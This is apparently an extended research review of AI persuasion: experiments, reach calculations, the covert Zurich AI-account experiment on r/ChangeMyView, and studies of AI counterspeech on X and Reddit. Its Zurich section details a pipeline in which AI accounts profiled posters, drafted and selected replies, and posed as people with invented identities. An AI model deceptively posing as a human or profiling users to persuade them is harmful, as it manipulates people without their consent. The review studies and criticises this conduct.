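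The meta-analysis seems to confirm that format matters, but its evidence on this point is weak. Taken alone, the difference between single messages and conversations was small and not significant. In a statistical model that also accounted for the topic and the AI model, single messages did worse by 0.49 standard deviations. That would be about 15 points, more than the entire effect of most conversations in these experiments. But the statistical model estimated six numbers from only 12 results, and its estimates implied that GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were more persuasive than GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit noise.

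Newer models do better than the average in that analysis. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), based on research from 2024 and 2025, found that conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos made to change people's minds, including real campaign ads. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven newer models outperformed campaign ads. These results also come from conversations, so they don't show that single AI comments have improved as much.

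### How much of the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the political experiments rated the same positions five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

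Over shorter periods, more survives. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues found that support for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition rose by about 13 percentage points right after a conversation and was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. (These points are the share of people who supported the policy, not ratings on a scale.)

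None of these studies measured whether the effect of a single comment lasted, but Chen and colleagues provide a rough comparison. Some of their participants watched a three-minute video, without being able to reply, in which a teacher explained why he supported the tuition policy. After five weeks, the video kept 56% of its effect on an index of three immigration questions, and the AI conversation kept 57%. The effect of a one-way message may therefore fade no faster than that of a conversation, though a moving personal story on video is quite different from a comment.

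### What one reply adds up to

The effect on each reader is only part of a reply's influence. Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller a distinction between receiving a message and accepting it, and nearly all the results so far concern acceptance. Total influence can be written as a product:

people reached × share who read the text × shift per reader × share of the shift that lasts

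Suppose 10,000 people open the rent-control thread, and 5% of them read a calm AI reply far down the page. The reply shifts each reader's support for rent caps by 7 points, as the 200-word messages did, and 14% of that shift lasts, as in the 2026 follow-up. The lasting shift across all visitors totals 10,000 × 0.05 × 7 × 0.14 = 490 points, or about 0.05 points per visitor.

| What the 10,000 people see | Share who read or take part | Shift | Share that lasts | Total points | Average per person |
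|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply far down the page | 5% | 7 | 14% | 490 | 0.05 |
| The same reply near the top | 40% | 7 | 14% | 3,920 | 0.39 |
| Reply far down, 50% more persuasive | 5% | 10.5 | 14% | 735 | 0.07 |
| Invitation to chat with an AI | 0.9% | 13 | 14% | 164 | 0.02 |

The 5% and 40% are invented, but the 0.9% comes from an ad offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot, which Chen and colleagues ran on Meta's platforms. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages. A conversation changes each person more than a comment does, but so few people accept the invitation that the comment has three times the total influence in this example.

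Moving the reply up the page multiplies its influence by eight, whereas making it 50% more persuasive multiplies it by only 1.5. Tappin (2025) argues more generally in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very persuasive message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one. A calm reply's tone could therefore matter most through its effect on reach. If readers upvote the heated reply and pass over the calm one, the calm reply could be more persuasive to each reader and still have less influence overall.

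The 7-point shift is the most doubtful number in the table. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. If 14% survives, the 7-point shift becomes 1 point and the reply far down the page has a total influence of about 70 points, less than half that of the invitation to chat. Nobody has measured whether the same discount applies to conversations. If it does, the invitation's total falls to about 23 points and the reply is ahead again.

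The same assumption affects a widely quoted cost estimate. Chen and colleagues calculated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary ads. They assumed that the chatbot's effect carries over to real life in full but that only 1% of the ads' effect does, the lowest figure any expert gave. With the experts' median of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per voter, much less than the chatbot. They chose the low figure as a conservative estimate of what ads can do, and they acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect.

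### Why little AI persuasion is visible outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects of AI persuasion aren't showing up in elections or online arguments, where they might be expected if AI persuades better than champion debaters. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of the spending. Tadepalli reasons that Republicans should have beaten their polls if the ads had changed many minds. Instead, they lost badly, and polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

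When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters texted, that is 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

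Tadepalli's closest example to an online thread is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell chips to China. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found the network. Tadepalli doubts that a comment from an unknown account in the usual AI style has changed anyone's mind. He thinks persuasion is easy in experiments because participants volunteer their attention and may not hold their views very strongly, while real audiences are harder to engage and more suspicious.

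In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues that being persuasive is the easy part, while getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, likewise expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and AI to reinforce existing habits more than it changes them.

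The election results are a poor test because campaigns did not choose at random where to spend, and ads made with AI are still one-way. The results do count against an effect of several points across the electorate. But the reply near the top of the thread in the example above moved the average visitor by only 0.39 points, which is too small a change for any election poll to detect. People might not notice it in themselves either. Someone whose support for rent caps went from 20 to 21 after reading a comment would probably say, truthfully, that no bot had changed her mind.

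The influence operations are better evidence about reach than about persuasion, because unread posts are not a test of whether readers would find them convincing. OpenAI's first report dates from 2024, so those operations also used much weaker models than the ones that beat the debaters.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that users now call on them in public political arguments, as people on X do with Grok. A reply that someone in the thread has requested probably gets more attention than one from an unknown account, though it may not persuade the person it contradicts. The effects of repeated exposure might also add up, but these experiments mostly measured the effect of one conversation at a time.

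Linch gives more weight to the weak signs of real-world influence than to the experiments, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a typical person and a typical professional. But Linch also thinks experiments may understate what models can do, because ethical rules keep researchers from letting models lie about who they are. The main example is a covert test on r/ChangeMyView, where AI accounts invented personal histories and posted replies in live threads.

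## The r/ChangeMyView field experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI models to write replies on r/ChangeMyView and posted them from accounts that passed for ordinary users. They did not ask the users or the moderators for consent, and after a public outcry they decided not to publish the study. *Can AI Change Your View?*, an anonymous extended abstract they wrote while the experiment was still running, reports their results and describes the experiment as the first large field experiment on AI persuasion. Unlike participants in a survey experiment, the people who read these replies had started the argument themselves, were not paid and did not know they were being studied.

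### From post to reply

The researchers automated most of the work. A new post, such as the one calling rent control a scam, went through six steps:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with access to web search, removed posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after December 2023, when the training data of the oldest model ended.
2. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and by how hard the post was to read.
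3. In the personalized condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. Models drafted 16 candidate replies.
5. A model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament, two at a time, until one was left.
6. An account posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and always between 10 minutes and three hours.

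A team member also read every comment. The preregistered plan, which Munger quotes in *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed this before or shortly after posting. If a comment was ethically problematic or mentioned that an AI had written it, the team would delete it and drop the post from the study.

In the generic condition, the models received only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also received the guesses about the poster. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B (Meta's open model) drafted the replies in both conditions. For the third condition, "community aligned", the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, to teach it the forum's writing style and unwritten norms.

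### The delta rates

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among regular users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Fine-tuned on successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human comments | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

Regular users had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. Experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

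These rates come from 478 posts, about 160 per condition. That works out to roughly 27 deltas for the generic replies, 29 for the personalized ones and 14 for the fine-tuned ones. The two-delta difference between personalized and generic replies is no evidence that guessing the poster's traits helped, which agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that telling a model about its audience adds little. The generic replies beat the fine-tuned ones by 7.8 percentage points, but the margin of error is about ±7 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 15 points.

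### Reconciling the counts

Published accounts give very different figures for the size of the experiment.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 1,061 posts | Posts the accounts had answered, according to the abstract |
| 478 posts | Those still up later, which the researchers used for the delta rates |
| 1,783 comments | Total number of AI comments in later reports |
| 1,532 comments | AI comments in the archive released after the experiment became public |

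The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed the released archive in *How Far Did They Go?* and found comments from 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. The accounts therefore rarely commented twice in a thread, so follow-up comments can't explain why 1,783 is so much larger than 1,061.

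Comments posted later explain only part of the difference. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the accounts averaged 10 to 15 posts a day. At that rate, another 722 comments would take at least seven weeks. But the abstract already covers the period up to March, and Jaidka and Ahmed write that the researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, after the study had ended. The accounts could have posted only about 250 more comments in that time.

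Hidden comments may account for some of the rest. The researchers told users that they had started with 34 accounts and that 21 of them were "shadow-banned" within two weeks, which hid their comments from other users. The larger total and the archive may include hidden comments that the 1,061 posts do not. The archive also covers five subreddits (Reddit forums), so some comments may have appeared outside r/ChangeMyView. It is smaller than the full total, perhaps because it lacks comments that had already been deleted.

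The success rate depends on the total used. Dividing 137 deltas by 1,783 comments gives 7.7%, about half the 14.6% average across the abstract's three conditions. The 7.7% is too low if the 1,783 include many comments that nobody could see, and the 14.6% is too high if the 478 posts are an unusually favorable selection.

### The missing posts

The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because those posts were later deleted. Munger, a social scientist who runs online field experiments, calls this a classic case of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select data based on something that happened after the treatment. An AI reply could affect whether a post stays up, for example if an annoyed poster deletes the discussion. Munger argues that the selection "could explain the entirety of the effect."

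A worst-case calculation suggests that the deleted posts can't explain the AI's overall advantage. If none of them had produced a delta, the AI's roughly 70 deltas would have come from 1,061 posts, a rate of 6.6%, which is still more than twice the human baseline. If deletions also fell evenly across the conditions, the generic and personalized replies would each score about 8%, clearly above the human rate. The fine-tuned replies would score about 4%, with a margin of error that includes the human rate.

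Deletion could still account for up to two-thirds of the gap between AI and human comments. Tan and colleagues note that moderators make sure posters reply promptly to challengers, so many of the deleted posts probably came from people who had lost interest and would not have given anyone a delta. If the researchers also left deleted posts out of the human baseline, most of this bias would cancel out. It is unclear from the abstract whether they did.

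### Other human baselines

The researchers randomly assigned posts among the three AI conditions, but not between AI and human replies. The "three to six times" advantage therefore comes from comparing two existing sets of comments, and its size depends on which human comments are included in the baseline.

The researchers sensibly used direct replies to the post, since the forum's rules require these to challenge some part of the poster's view, while comments further down may agree with it. They also counted a human reply as successful if anyone earned a delta in the discussion beneath it, which slightly inflates the human baseline.

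Counting every comment gives a much lower rate. Priniski and Horne (2018), in *Attitude Change on Reddit's Change My View*, studied 500 of the forum's top threads and found about two deltas per 400 comments. *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022) covers nine years of posts on social and political topics, in which 38,165 of 3,690,687 comments earned a delta. Original posters replied to another 504,550 comments without awarding one, so the rate is much higher among comments that the poster clearly read.

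| Human comments in the baseline | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| All comments in top threads | 0.5% |
| All comments on social and political posts | 1.0% |
| Direct replies to the post (the Zurich baseline) | 2.7% |
| Comments on social and political posts that the poster answered | 7.0% |

The last row suggests that part of the AI's advantage may come from getting the poster's attention, since an account that replies about 15 minutes after a post appears is likely to arrive while the poster is still reading. But attention is probably not the whole explanation, because the generic replies earned deltas at a rate of 16.8%, even counting replies the poster ignored.

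Replying early isn't enough to explain the generic replies' success either. Tan and colleagues found that the first two challengers were three times as likely to succeed as the tenth, so their advantage over an average challenger must be smaller than threefold. The generic replies did about six times as well as the average direct reply. The Zurich researchers also report that their results held when they controlled for the time between the post and the comment.

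### Effort, invention and selection

Munger objects that the comparison controls for neither effort nor truth. The median comment in the archive has 226 words, and half have between 200 and 256. Few people write that much under every post they answer, and longer comments earn more deltas, which is a good reason to doubt that the style of the AI replies explains their success. The difference in effort matters less if the question is what AI accounts can do in a thread, since tireless effort is one of their advantages.

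Many of the comments also relied on invented experience. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. The Decoder suggests that this tactic belonged to the personalized condition, but only about a third of posts were in that condition. Unless comments from that condition are heavily overrepresented in the archive, accounts in the other conditions must have invented identities too. An assistant that doesn't pretend to be a person couldn't use such stories, so it might earn fewer deltas than the experiment's accounts did.

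Because of the tournament, these replies also differ from what an ordinary user would get by pasting a post into a chatbot. Suppose a quarter of all drafts have a 30% chance of earning a delta and the rest have a 10% chance. With 16 drafts, there is a 99% chance that at least one is from the stronger group. A judge that always picked the strongest draft would therefore succeed nearly 30% of the time, compared with 15% for a judge that picked at random.

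Some evidence suggests that the judge was closer to random. In *Change My View?*, Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) had two versions of Llama 3.1 forecast from unfinished discussions on the forum whether the poster would award a delta. The forecasts were slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, even after the researchers rescaled them to fit a sample of real outcomes. But choosing between two replies to the same post may be easier than forecasting the outcome of a discussion, and the Zurich team may have used a better judge. The Zurich experiment had no group of posts that received the first draft instead of the winner, so nobody can tell how much the tournament added.

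### What a delta is worth

A delta can mark a small concession. Priniski and Horne note that users may award one when they change their mind only partially, and Freeborn and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that earn one: abandoning a view, modifying it, and acknowledging a good point while keeping it. In the Zurich researchers' example discussion, a poster argues that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more, and a commenter replies that this would breed resentment among colleagues. The poster awards a delta and thanks the commenter for raising factors he had ignored, but he doesn't say that he has given up the idea.

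A rate of 17% therefore doesn't mean 17% of posters switched sides. The rent-control poster could give a delta for the point about children staying in their schools and still oppose every cap. Deltas for human comments have the same limitation, but AI replies could be especially good at winning small concessions, for example by raising a point the poster had missed.

The experiment relied on posters who had asked for counterarguments, and it included relatively few of the most divisive arguments. Its filter removed posts about recent events, so the AI accounts stayed out of most arguments about the news in the months after the 2024 US election. The comments that Jaidka and Ahmed reproduce include a defense of Costco's chicken and a dispute about a television character's loyalties.

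Differences in topic could also distort the comparison between AI and human commenters. Priniski and Horne found that threads on social and moral questions drew about 30% more comments than other threads but roughly the same number of deltas, so each comment was less likely on average to earn one. If the filter left the AI accounts with a larger share of lighter topics than human commenters had, some of the AI's lead comes from easier posts. The Zurich researchers report consistent results across topics, but with about 70 deltas, the study could have detected only very large differences between topics.

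The experiment provides one weak sign of how silent readers reacted. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of comment karma, which Reddit calculates from other users' votes. That is between five and ten points per comment, depending on which comment total is used, and the researchers don't report how it compares with the karma of human comments. The karma suggests that readers didn't reject the comments, but it doesn't show that the comments persuaded them, because many people upvote arguments they already agree with.

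### OpenAI's offline tests

OpenAI has also used r/ChangeMyView to measure how persuasive its models are. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI worked from a downloaded copy of the discussions and did not experiment on users.

A test on archived threads avoids several of the problems above. Researchers can compare an AI reply with the human replies to the same post, so topic, timing and deleted posts don't distort the result. They could also write the same reply in calm, heated, plain and hedged versions. But the original poster has left the thread, so someone else has to judge which reply is more persuasive. That person may not hold the poster's view and, like the readers of the civil climate messages, may rate an argument highly without changing position.

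Munger thinks the Zurich study is the same experiment as OpenAI's, run in the field, and that any difference in results would come from the posters' belief that they were talking to people. But different people judged the replies in the two studies, which could matter just as much.

### What the experiment shows about style

The Zurich researchers did not vary the tone of the replies, including how calm or hedged they were. The generic and personalized conditions differed in what the models knew about the poster.

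The fine-tuned condition is the closest the study comes to a test of style. Its replies imitated the comments of successful human users, yet earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones. This does not establish that a typical AI style works better than a human one. A single fine-tuned model wrote all 16 drafts for each of these posts, whereas three models wrote the drafts in the generic condition, which gave the judge more variety to choose from. Fine-tuning can also change the length of a reply and the quality of its arguments along with its style. The gap also rests on roughly 13 deltas.

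The generic replies may not have sounded much like an ordinary AI assistant. The archive doesn't record which condition or model produced each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could only describe the comments as a group. They used the language model Llama 3.3 to check each comment for a set of rhetorical moves.

| Move | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees, corrects the poster or reframes a premise | 93.3% |
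| Cites an outside source, such as a law or a study | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point, partly agrees or acknowledges a concern | 72.6% |
| Appeals to direct personal experience | 64.7% |
| Refers to a social identity of the other person | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the writer | 42.9% |
| Makes a prediction or causal claim with unwarranted certainty | 27.2% |

The shares of comments that disagreed and that conceded a point add up to 165.9%, so at least 65.9% of the comments did both. This combination resembles a two-sided message that answers the other side, which was the most persuasive kind on average in O'Keefe's meta-analysis. It is also typical of AI assistants.

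In other respects the comments were far from calm and hedged. One tells a poster who wants to end voting rights at 50 that the idea is "ridiculously ageist". Another begins "No way." Jaidka and Ahmed did not count hedges, but their rules barred the model from marking a comment as overconfident if it contained an explicit hedge such as "I think" or "probably". The model marked 27% of the comments as overconfident, so at least that share made a strong claim without an explicit hedge. The other 73% may or may not have hedged.

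404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces comments that are just as varied. In one, an account posing as an abuse survivor agrees with the poster more than once, writes "lol" and ends with a smiley. In another, an account posing as a Black man accuses people of playing a "victim game". Overall, the comments sound more like a confident, experienced Reddit user who is willing to grant a point than like an AI assistant in its default state.

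### How far to trust the coding

Jaidka and Ahmed checked some of the labels more carefully than others. Two people reviewed 400 examples for the cognitive bias labels, which include unwarranted certainty, and agreed with the model about 95% of the time. The researchers treat that figure as an upper bound because they had used the same examples to revise their instructions. They also reviewed 100 comments for identity claims and found no systematic errors. They relied on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme for concession, disagreement and authority, the labels that matter most for style.

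Some of the printed examples look doubtful. The label for referring to the other person's identity should cover the poster's own characteristics, but the marked words in two examples, "Teenagers" and "American tourists", refer to groups under discussion. A comment marked as purely agreeing begins "The US actually has perfect conditions for extensive public transit" and adds that size "isn't the real issue". That reads like a rebuttal, though the paper prints only the start of the comment. The labels also record only whether a move occurs, so half a sentence of agreement in a 226-word attack counts as a concession.

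The comparison with human writers is weaker still. Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts disagreed more and cited outside sources more than people on the forum do, but they take the human figures from two earlier papers about other threads. One of those papers found about as much agreement as disagreement. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster, and nearly all of the AI comments were probably direct replies, because there was barely more than one per thread. A human sample that includes comments further down, where people may agree, would contain less disagreement for that reason alone. Jaidka and Ahmed say that a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done.

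They also didn't relate the moves to deltas, so we can't tell from their analysis whether the concessions helped. Freeborn and colleagues found some evidence that concessions help in human comments. They used a language model to label replies in 3,051 of the older discussions that Tan and colleagues collected, then related ten strategies to whether the poster awarded a delta.

| Strategy | Coefficient | p-value |
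|---|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 | below 0.001 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 | 0.298 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 | 0.029 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 | below 0.001 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 | below 0.001 |

A positive coefficient means that the strategy is associated with more deltas. The coefficients come from a model that combines each strategy with a language model's forecast of success, so their signs are easier to interpret than their sizes. On this evidence, the Zurich accounts combined the most successful strategy, concession, with one of the least successful, directly challenging the poster's reasoning.

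Concession may be partly a result of persuasion, however. Challengers have good reason to become friendlier when a poster softens, and posters who hold firm are more likely to get blunt objections. The Zurich replies largely avoid this problem because the accounts usually wrote one comment per thread, before the poster had answered them. If researchers could determine which archived comments earned deltas, they could test whether the replies that conceded a point did better.

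## Replies to hostile posts and the question of backlash

The posters on r/ChangeMyView had invited counterarguments, but the person who called rent control a scam pushed by "liars or idiots" had not. A stranger's calm reply might make her angrier or more stubborn. People call this backlash, but the word covers three different outcomes.

| Outcome | Example | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
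| Backfire | Her support for rent caps falls from 20 to 15 out of 100. | Agreement ratings, compared with a control group |
| More hostile behavior | She posts more insults over the next two weeks. | Counts of hateful posts, software that scores how toxic a text is, and whether she deletes the original post |
| Rejection of the speaker | She calls the replier a shill, and her support stays at 20. | Ratings of trust, or a count of replies that attack the person |

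A hostile poster's behavior and beliefs can change separately. She might insult the replier in public but privately think the reply made a fair point about schools. She might also become politer because she fears losing her account, while her view stays the same. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) raises this problem for research on counterspeech, which means public replies that oppose hateful or abusive posts. Most of these studies measure how much hate speech people post afterward, but a drop in hate speech need not mean a change of belief.

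Most evidence on backfire comes from surveys, because researchers who experiment on social media can see what people post but can rarely ask what they think. Survey researchers can ask people what they think but rarely see what they post, so most evidence on hostile behavior comes from social media platforms.

### The backfire effect

In 2010, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some corrections strengthened false beliefs among people whose politics the corrections contradicted. If this effect were common, arguing with committed partisans would be worse than not replying.

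Later researchers mostly failed to find a backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. None of the corrections triggered backfire, even on the polarized issues where they would most expect it. They concluded that people generally heed factual information, even when it challenges their ideology.

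Studies that find backfire tend to find it in subgroups, and the subgroups differ from study to study. Chance alone could produce that pattern. If researchers test 20 subgroups at the usual 5% level and there is no real effect, they have about a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

Reviewers have drawn similar conclusions. Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* judged that backfire is not reason enough to avoid correcting people. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no backfire risk. It also describes a different side effect, in which fact-checks and media literacy tips make people more suspicious of both true and false information.

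Researchers currently dispute how much corrections help. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín of 75 studies on scientific misinformation found an average effect of 0.11 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. With the 30-point standard deviation used earlier, that is about 3 points on a 0–100 scale, with an interval from −1 to +8. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues argue in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025) that this null result is mistaken. Chan and Albarracín defend their way of combining the studies in *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). Even the disputed estimate leaves little room for a large average backfire.

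These experiments mostly test factual claims, whereas the rent-control post is mostly opinion. But arguing about opinions doesn't seem especially prone to backfire either, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI won over many people who had opposed the position it argued for. The bigger limitation is that survey participants don't have to back down in front of an audience.

### Reactance

Psychologists call the urge to resist pressure reactance. People who feel that someone is trying to take away their freedom to think or say something want to reassert it, and the easiest way is to repeat their view more forcefully. *Echoes of Discord* (2025) raises the possibility that hateful posters may see counterspeech as coercive and become more attached to their beliefs.

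Reactance is a response to pressure, so it should depend on wording as well as on disagreement. "You should delete this" puts more pressure on the poster than "Rent caps also keep children in their schools." Hedges and acknowledgment leave the decision with the reader, so a calm, hedged reply should probably provoke less resistance than a blunt one. A warning that a post could get the poster fired should provoke more resistance than an appeal to sympathy.

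### AI replies under hateful posts on X

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, compared warnings with appeals to empathy in a field experiment on X. In June and July 2024, they searched for posts containing hateful keywords, checked the posts by hand and randomly assigned the users who wrote them to one of five conditions. One group received no reply. The other four received either a stock message or a reply that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote for that post, and each reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The final sample was 2,664 users.

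The researchers instructed the model to write two or three short sentences, 30 to 40 words in all, in a respectful and constructive tone without confrontational language, which is close to the calm register. Under a post that called Joe Biden a Nazi, the model wrote that the label was disrespectful to people who had suffered under the real Nazi regime and left no room for constructive dialogue. The researchers posted the replies from accounts with unisex English names, and also used these accounts to post harmless remarks about things like sunsets so that they would look natural.

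They then followed each user for two weeks.

| Reply | Users who deleted the hateful post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock message, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| AI reply, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Stock message, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| AI reply, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Bär and colleagues adjusted these comparisons for the users' earlier behavior and account details. Users who received the AI's appeal to empathy were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who received nothing (p = 0.035). The AI's warning led to 0.84 more hateful posts than the stock warning did (p = 0.032), and the AI's appeal to empathy raised toxicity 2.8 percentage points more than the stock appeal did (p = 0.048). Only the stock warning significantly reduced hateful posting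 compared with no reply, by about one post (p = 0.022).

The evidence of harm is weaker than the title suggests. The main analysis includes 12 comparisons with the no-reply group and six between AI and stock messages. Four of the 18 have p-values below 0.05, where about one would be expected by chance, but none is close to the threshold of about 0.003 set by a common correction for 18 tests. The difference in deletions is also small in absolute terms. Of roughly 530 users per condition, about 38 deleted their post after no reply and about 20 after the AI's appeal to empathy. The evidence that these AI replies did little good is stronger, since neither kind did significantly better than no reply on any of the three outcomes.

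Both empathy conditions had fewer deletions than both warning conditions. This doesn't fit the simple account of reactance, in which more pressure produces more resistance, because warnings put more pressure on people than appeals to empathy do. Perhaps a gentle reply seems to open a discussion, and posters leave their posts up to defend them.

The experiment can't show whether AI authorship caused the difference from the stock messages, because the AI replies were also tailored to each post and no group received tailored replies written by people. Tone may have differed too. Bär and colleagues illustrate a warning with a message that begins "This is hate speech!", but they told the model to stay neutral and factual. A blunt warning may be more effective than a calm one. The researchers suspect that users recognized the tailored replies as machine-written and resisted them.

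They also didn't ask anyone about their beliefs, so "backfire" in the paper's title means more hostile behavior or less regret, not the change of view that Wood and Porter looked for.

### Why another study seems to disagree

Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They used 36 setups of a language model, Llama 2 13B, to answer 128 toxic comments from five political forums on Reddit. Some setups added earlier messages from the thread or the commenter's past comments to the prompt, and others retrained the model on example replies. About 4,800 online workers rated replies from seven of the setups.

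Part of the disagreement comes from the word "generic". Bär and colleagues used it for stock messages that ignore what the post says. Cima and colleagues used it for replies that the AI wrote after reading only the toxic comment, which Bär and colleagues called contextualized. Cima and colleagues tested no stock messages, and Bär and colleagues gave their model no thread or user history. The two papers compare different pairs of replies, so both titles can be true.

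The outcomes also differ. Cima and colleagues asked the workers how likely a reply was to bring the toxic user back to civil discussion and to calm the wider conversation. The workers were predicting other people's reactions, and they agreed little about which replies were better. Cima and colleagues stress that these ratings are not evidence of changed behavior and cite the X experiment as a reason for caution.

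The audience differs for the same reason. A crowd worker reading an exchange has no stake in it, while someone who wrote a hateful post has just had a stranger correct her in public. Because these two differences occur together, it is unclear how much each contributes. Researchers could separate them by asking outsiders to rate the replies that Bär and colleagues posted.

The choice of model explains less. Cima and colleagues got their good ratings with an older, smaller model, and Bär and colleagues say that replies from GPT-4 looked no different in quality from the ones in their study. The prompt matters more, but only for differences within each study. Two setups that just added context to the prompt produced replies rated at least as highly as the baseline. The four setups that retrained the model did worse, often because their replies were short and no longer sounded like an intervention,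 and some replies were toxic.

The replies that the workers preferred were formulaic, and 90% of the replies from the untrained setups contained at least one standard moderation phrase. Workers rated these replies as more artificial, but also as more adequate and persuasive. They rated replies whose main emotion was anger as less persuasive. Outsiders may like a calm, official-sounding reply because it resembles what they think a moderator should write, whether or not it influences the person who receives it.

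### Human-written replies and the people watching

For comparison, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) tested replies without AI, from accounts run by people, in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. They randomly assigned the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets to receive no reply, a message of disapproval, or one of three messages that asked them to consider a minority's point of view.

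Of the senders who received a perspective message, 8.7% deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% of the control group, who received no reply (p = 0.003). The deletion rate among those who received a disapproval message was 6.6%, which was not significantly different from the control group. The xenophobic share of senders' tweets did not change significantly over the next four weeks.

This result makes it harder to blame AI for the drop in deletions that Bär and colleagues found. Their stock appeal to empathy, written by people, lowered deletions almost as much as the AI-written ones did (2.6 percentage points, p = 0.055). The experiments must differ in their messages, users or platform. Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile and that users there face fewer repercussions.

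Gennaro and colleagues also found that xenophobic tweets averaged 1.98 likes when nobody replied and 0.91 when a perspective message appeared underneath. Deleted tweets can't collect likes, but if they were as popular as the rest, the extra deletions would have reduced likes by only about 4%, and likes fell by 54%. The reply may have made onlookers reluctant to endorse the tweet in public. The evidence is tentative because the p-value rises from 0.04 to 0.08 after correction for multiple tests.

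Of the senders' 418 replies to the counterspeech accounts, 180 (43%) repeated the xenophobic message or attacked the account, 225 were neutral and 13 apologized. The intervention increased deletions and did not increase xenophobic posting, even though someone reading such a thread would see a backlash. Angry replies are a good measure of whether senders reject the speaker, but a poor guide to what they do next.

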